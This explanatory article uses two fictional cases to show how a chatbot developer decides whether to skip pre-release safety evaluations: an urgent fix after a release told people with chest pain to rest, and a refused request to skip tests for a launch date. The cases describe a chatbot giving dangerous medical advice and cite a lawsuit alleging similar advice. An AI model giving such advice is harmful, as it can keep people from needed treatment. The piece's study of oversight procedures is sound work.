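The developer, people and figures in these two cases are fictional. An engineer asks to skip part of the evaluations because a chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice. That week, a product team asks to skip the same evaluations to meet a launch date.

The medical fault is realistic. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

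### Tuesday night: what the engineer tries first

At 22:10 on a Tuesday, the support team receives its third complaint that the chatbot told someone with chest pain and breathlessness to rest until morning. Anna Dunn, the engineer on call, types in the same symptoms and gets the same advice. The fault began with version 7.2, released the day before.

At 22:25 Dunn switches off the chatbot's health feature, which answers questions about symptoms and medicines. This adds protection, so she doesn't need anyone's approval. Judging by a sample of conversations, dangerous answers fall from about 15 an hour to three. The rest come from ordinary conversations in which people mention a symptom in passing. For example, someone planning a long flight adds that one calf has been swollen since their last flight.

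Dunn then looks for a way to stop the rest without releasing anything new. Going back to version 7.1 would reopen a security hole that lets attackers read other customers' files. The rollback might also be slow, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o without destabilising the service. She tries a new line in the system prompt on a test copy, but the model still gives the bad advice in 11 of 40 trial conversations.

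A broader filter could block every conversation that mentions a symptom or a medicine. That would be about 5% of all conversations, including those with parents asking how to help a choking child. The doctor on call thinks blocking them would do more harm than the three dangerous answers an hour.

Meanwhile, Dunn's team traces the fault to a batch of training examples and repeats the last stage of training without that batch. The corrected version, 7.3, is ready at 02:00 on Wednesday. The full evaluations take 48 hours.

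### 02:00 to 04:00: the tests that fit

Dunn starts the full evaluations immediately and opens an override request at 02:05. If she waited for a decision before starting the tests, version 7.3 would run longer without them. The automated tests that can finish within two hours run first.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also starts with automated tests and reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies, for when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. But these tests are designed to detect severe dangers, and would probably not catch a chatbot that tells people with chest pain to rest. The framework might not apply to a fix like this one, because it covers incremental updates only if they increase capability by an unexpectedly large amount. OpenAI tests health answers separately, in its ordinary safety evaluations.

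A developer can't demand a perfect score on medical questions. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases. The best model's advice had the potential to cause severe harm 8.9% of the time, and the worst model's 24.5%. Dunn's team therefore compares version 7.3 with version 7.1, the last version without the new fault, on its own set of 100 cases.

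| Test | Timing | Result by 04:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 conversations modelled on the complaints | Before release | No dangerous answers (version 7.2 gave 48) |
| 100 general medical cases | Before release | 9 potentially harmful answers (version 7.1 gave 10) |
| Automated tests for help with weapons and hacking | Before release | No worse than version 7.2 |
| Known jailbreaks | Before release | No worse than version 7.2 |
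| Conversations of more than 50 messages | Deferred to Friday | None yet |
| The complaint conversations in 30 other languages | Deferred to Friday | None yet |
| Expert red-teaming | Deferred to Friday | None yet |

There were no dangerous answers in 300 conversations, so the true rate for questions like these is probably below 1%. The difference between nine and ten harmful answers is too small to mean anything, so it gives no sign that the fix has made other medical advice worse. The developer lets no one skip the weapons tests, so the release would have had to wait if those tests had taken longer than two hours.

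### 04:15: the decision

The release system calls the approver on duty at 03:30, while the last tests are running. She doesn't answer within ten minutes, so it calls her deputy, Tom Marsh. He works on another team, has a different manager from Dunn and had no part in the fix. He reads the results as they arrive and tries a dozen questions of his own on the test copy.

Marsh then compares the harm of waiting with the harm of skipping the deferred tests. The tests will finish at about 02:00 on Friday, so releasing version 7.3 now would save about 46 hours and prevent about 138 dangerous answers, at three an hour. The developer's records suggest a 4% chance that the deferred tests would find a serious fault in a hurried fix. If version 7.3 handles 5% of traffic, Marsh estimates that such a fault could cause 1,000 dangerous answers before anyone stopped it. The expected harm of skipping the tests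 is therefore 40 dangerous answers, which is less than the 138 expected from waiting, so he can approve the release.

He couldn't approve it for all users. A fault could then reach 20 times as many people, which would raise the expected harm to 800 dangerous answers.

The release system sends version 7.3 only the conversations that mention a symptom or a medicine, because a random 5% of users would include few of the people at risk. The broader filter would have refused these conversations, but version 7.3 answers them.

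Marsh also sets a 72-hour limit and requires extra monitoring. A second AI model will check every answer from version 7.3, and a doctor will read the ones it flags. If it flags more than five in an hour, or if a deferred test fails, the release system will automatically switch traffic back to version 7.2, with the health feature still off. Dunn shows him that the switch back works. He approves the override at 04:15, and she releases version 7.3 five minutes later.

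American bank examiners have long expected something similar when a bank changes its software urgently. *Emergency Modifications*, a page from their 2004 handbook, calls for shortened versions of the usual request, evaluation and approval, followed by a detailed evaluation as soon as possible. A bank that can't test a change thoroughly beforehand must have backups and a procedure for undoing the change.

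### The completed record

Dunn writes the reason and the alternatives, Marsh writes the estimates and limits, and the release system fills in most of the rest. The last two rows date from the following week.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requested and carried out by | Anna Dunn, requested Wednesday 02:05, released 04:20 |
| Approved by | Tom Marsh, deputy approver, 04:15 |
| Version and scope | 7.3 only, for conversations that mention symptoms or medicines, up to 5% of traffic |
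| Tests skipped | Long conversations, other languages, expert red-teaming |
| Reason | About three dangerous answers an hour (support team's complaints attached) |
| Alternatives | Health feature already off; version 7.1, a prompt edit and a broader filter rejected |
| Estimates | Waiting: 138 dangerous answers. Skipping: 4% × 1,000 = 40 |
| Expiry | Saturday 04:20 |
| Substitute safeguards | Second model checks every answer; doctor reads flagged ones |
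| Fallback | Version 7.2 with the health feature off |
| Deferred tests | Two passed on Friday, the language test on Monday at 10:20 |
| Reviewer's finding | Override justified; it ran 54 hours past its expiry |

### A week later: the reviewer's finding

Ruth Keller, an engineer from another team, reviews the override with a colleague from internal audit. She begins on Wednesday at 11:00 and confirms the complaints with the support team. The legal department starts checking whether any user came to harm, because harm could trigger a deadline for reporting to a regulator. OpenAI includes the same check in its procedure for safety incidents.

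On Friday afternoon Keller finishes the main review and finds that Marsh's decision was sound given what he knew at the time. By then the red-teaming and long-conversation tests have passed, but the language test hasn't started because it is waiting for computing power behind another team's training run.

The following Wednesday, Keller compares the record with the release system's log and finds the fault. The override expired at 04:20 on Saturday, but version 7.3 was still handling the same conversations on Monday morning. Engineers had set the release system to end an override if a deferred test had failed by the deadline, but the language test hadn't run at all. The only warning was an e-mail to Dunn, who was off for the weekend. Keller had seen on Friday that the test was late and assumed the timer would end the override.

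The test passed on Monday, and the doctor found only two dangerous answers from version 7.3 in the whole period. The timer's failure may have spared users some harm, because going back to version 7.2 would have led to roughly 160 dangerous answers over those 54 hours. But this was luck, because nobody had checked how well the monitoring model worked in Portuguese. If version 7.3 had been giving bad advice in that language, it could have continued all weekend.

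Someone should have asked for a renewal on Friday. An approver would then have known that one test was missing and could have moved it up the queue, or extended the override for English only. The fallback also needed more thought, because Marsh had chosen one he wouldn't have wanted to use if version 7.3 was working well.

Keller recommends three changes. The release system should treat an unfinished test as not passed, deferred tests should go to the front of the queue, and the system should phone the approver on duty 12 hours before an override expires. Nobody faces discipline, because everyone honestly recorded what they did. The auditor writes the part of the finding that concerns Keller's own mistake, and also checks the year's other overrides and finds one that ran nine hours past its expiry.

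The developer logs the 54 hours as a breach of its procedure, separate from the override. OpenAI similarly promises in its Preparedness Framework to track and investigate any possible breach of the framework that someone reports or the company otherwise identifies.

### The same request for a launch date

On Thursday at 10:00, while Dunn's override is still in effect, the product manager Paul Price asks to skip the same three tests for version 8.0, which his team plans to launch at a conference on Friday evening. He points out that Marsh waived these tests only the day before.

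The request fails at the first step. The form has one field for how waiting would harm people outside the company, and another for evidence of that harm from someone other than the requester. Price writes that 40,000 people have registered for the launch and that a delay would be embarrassing, but he leaves the evidence field blank. Neither of his reasons is on the developer's list of grounds for an override. If waiting harms nobody outside the company, the request fails the test that Marsh used even when the chance of a serious fault is tiny.

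The approver on duty refuses at 10:20 because there is no emergency, so she doesn't need to discuss which tests might fit into the time available or what limits to set. Price then suggests calling the release a "preview" for 10,000 customers. She replies that the tests apply to any version that customers can use, and adds his suggestion to the record.

The short record contains Price's name, the time, the version, the tests he wanted to skip, his reasons in his own words, and the approver's name and reason for refusing. If his team asks again on Friday and calls version 8.0 an urgent fix, the next approver will see the earlier request.

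The release system blocks version 8.0 until the tests pass. They start on Thursday at 11:00 and finish on Saturday, and the team launches on Monday. The tests find nothing wrong, but the approver's decision to refuse the override was still right given what the approver knew on Thursday.

### Questions an outsider can ask

Much of a procedure can be judged by reading it. FFIEC's *Appendix A*, from the same 2004 handbook for American bank examiners, says they can often answer a question with yes or no, as long as they adequately document any material findings. Regulators replaced that part of the handbook in 2024 and updated the examination procedures, according to OCC's *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2024).

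*Emergency Changes*, an IT standard from the US state of Georgia, has a single sentence requiring a process for defining, testing, documenting and authorising emergency changes, among other steps. An organisation could meet that requirement just by writing a procedure, so answering most of the questions below requires completed records or logs as well as the policy.

1. Does a dated policy list the checks that nobody may override, and the grounds for overriding the others?
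2. Do the last ten override records each name a requester, an approver and a reviewer, and does the staff list show that the approver didn't work for the requester?
3. Does each record contain the test results and risk estimates as they stood before the approval?
4. Does each record explain why withdrawing the feature or restoring an earlier version wasn't enough?
5. Does the release log show that every override ended on time? (The fictional developer would fail this one.)
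6. Does every deferred test have a deadline, a completion date and a result?
7. Does every version now in use have either a full set of passed tests or an override record?
8. Do the records include any refused requests, and does the release log show that those versions waited for their tests?
9. For the last review that found a fault, does a later document show that someone fixed it?
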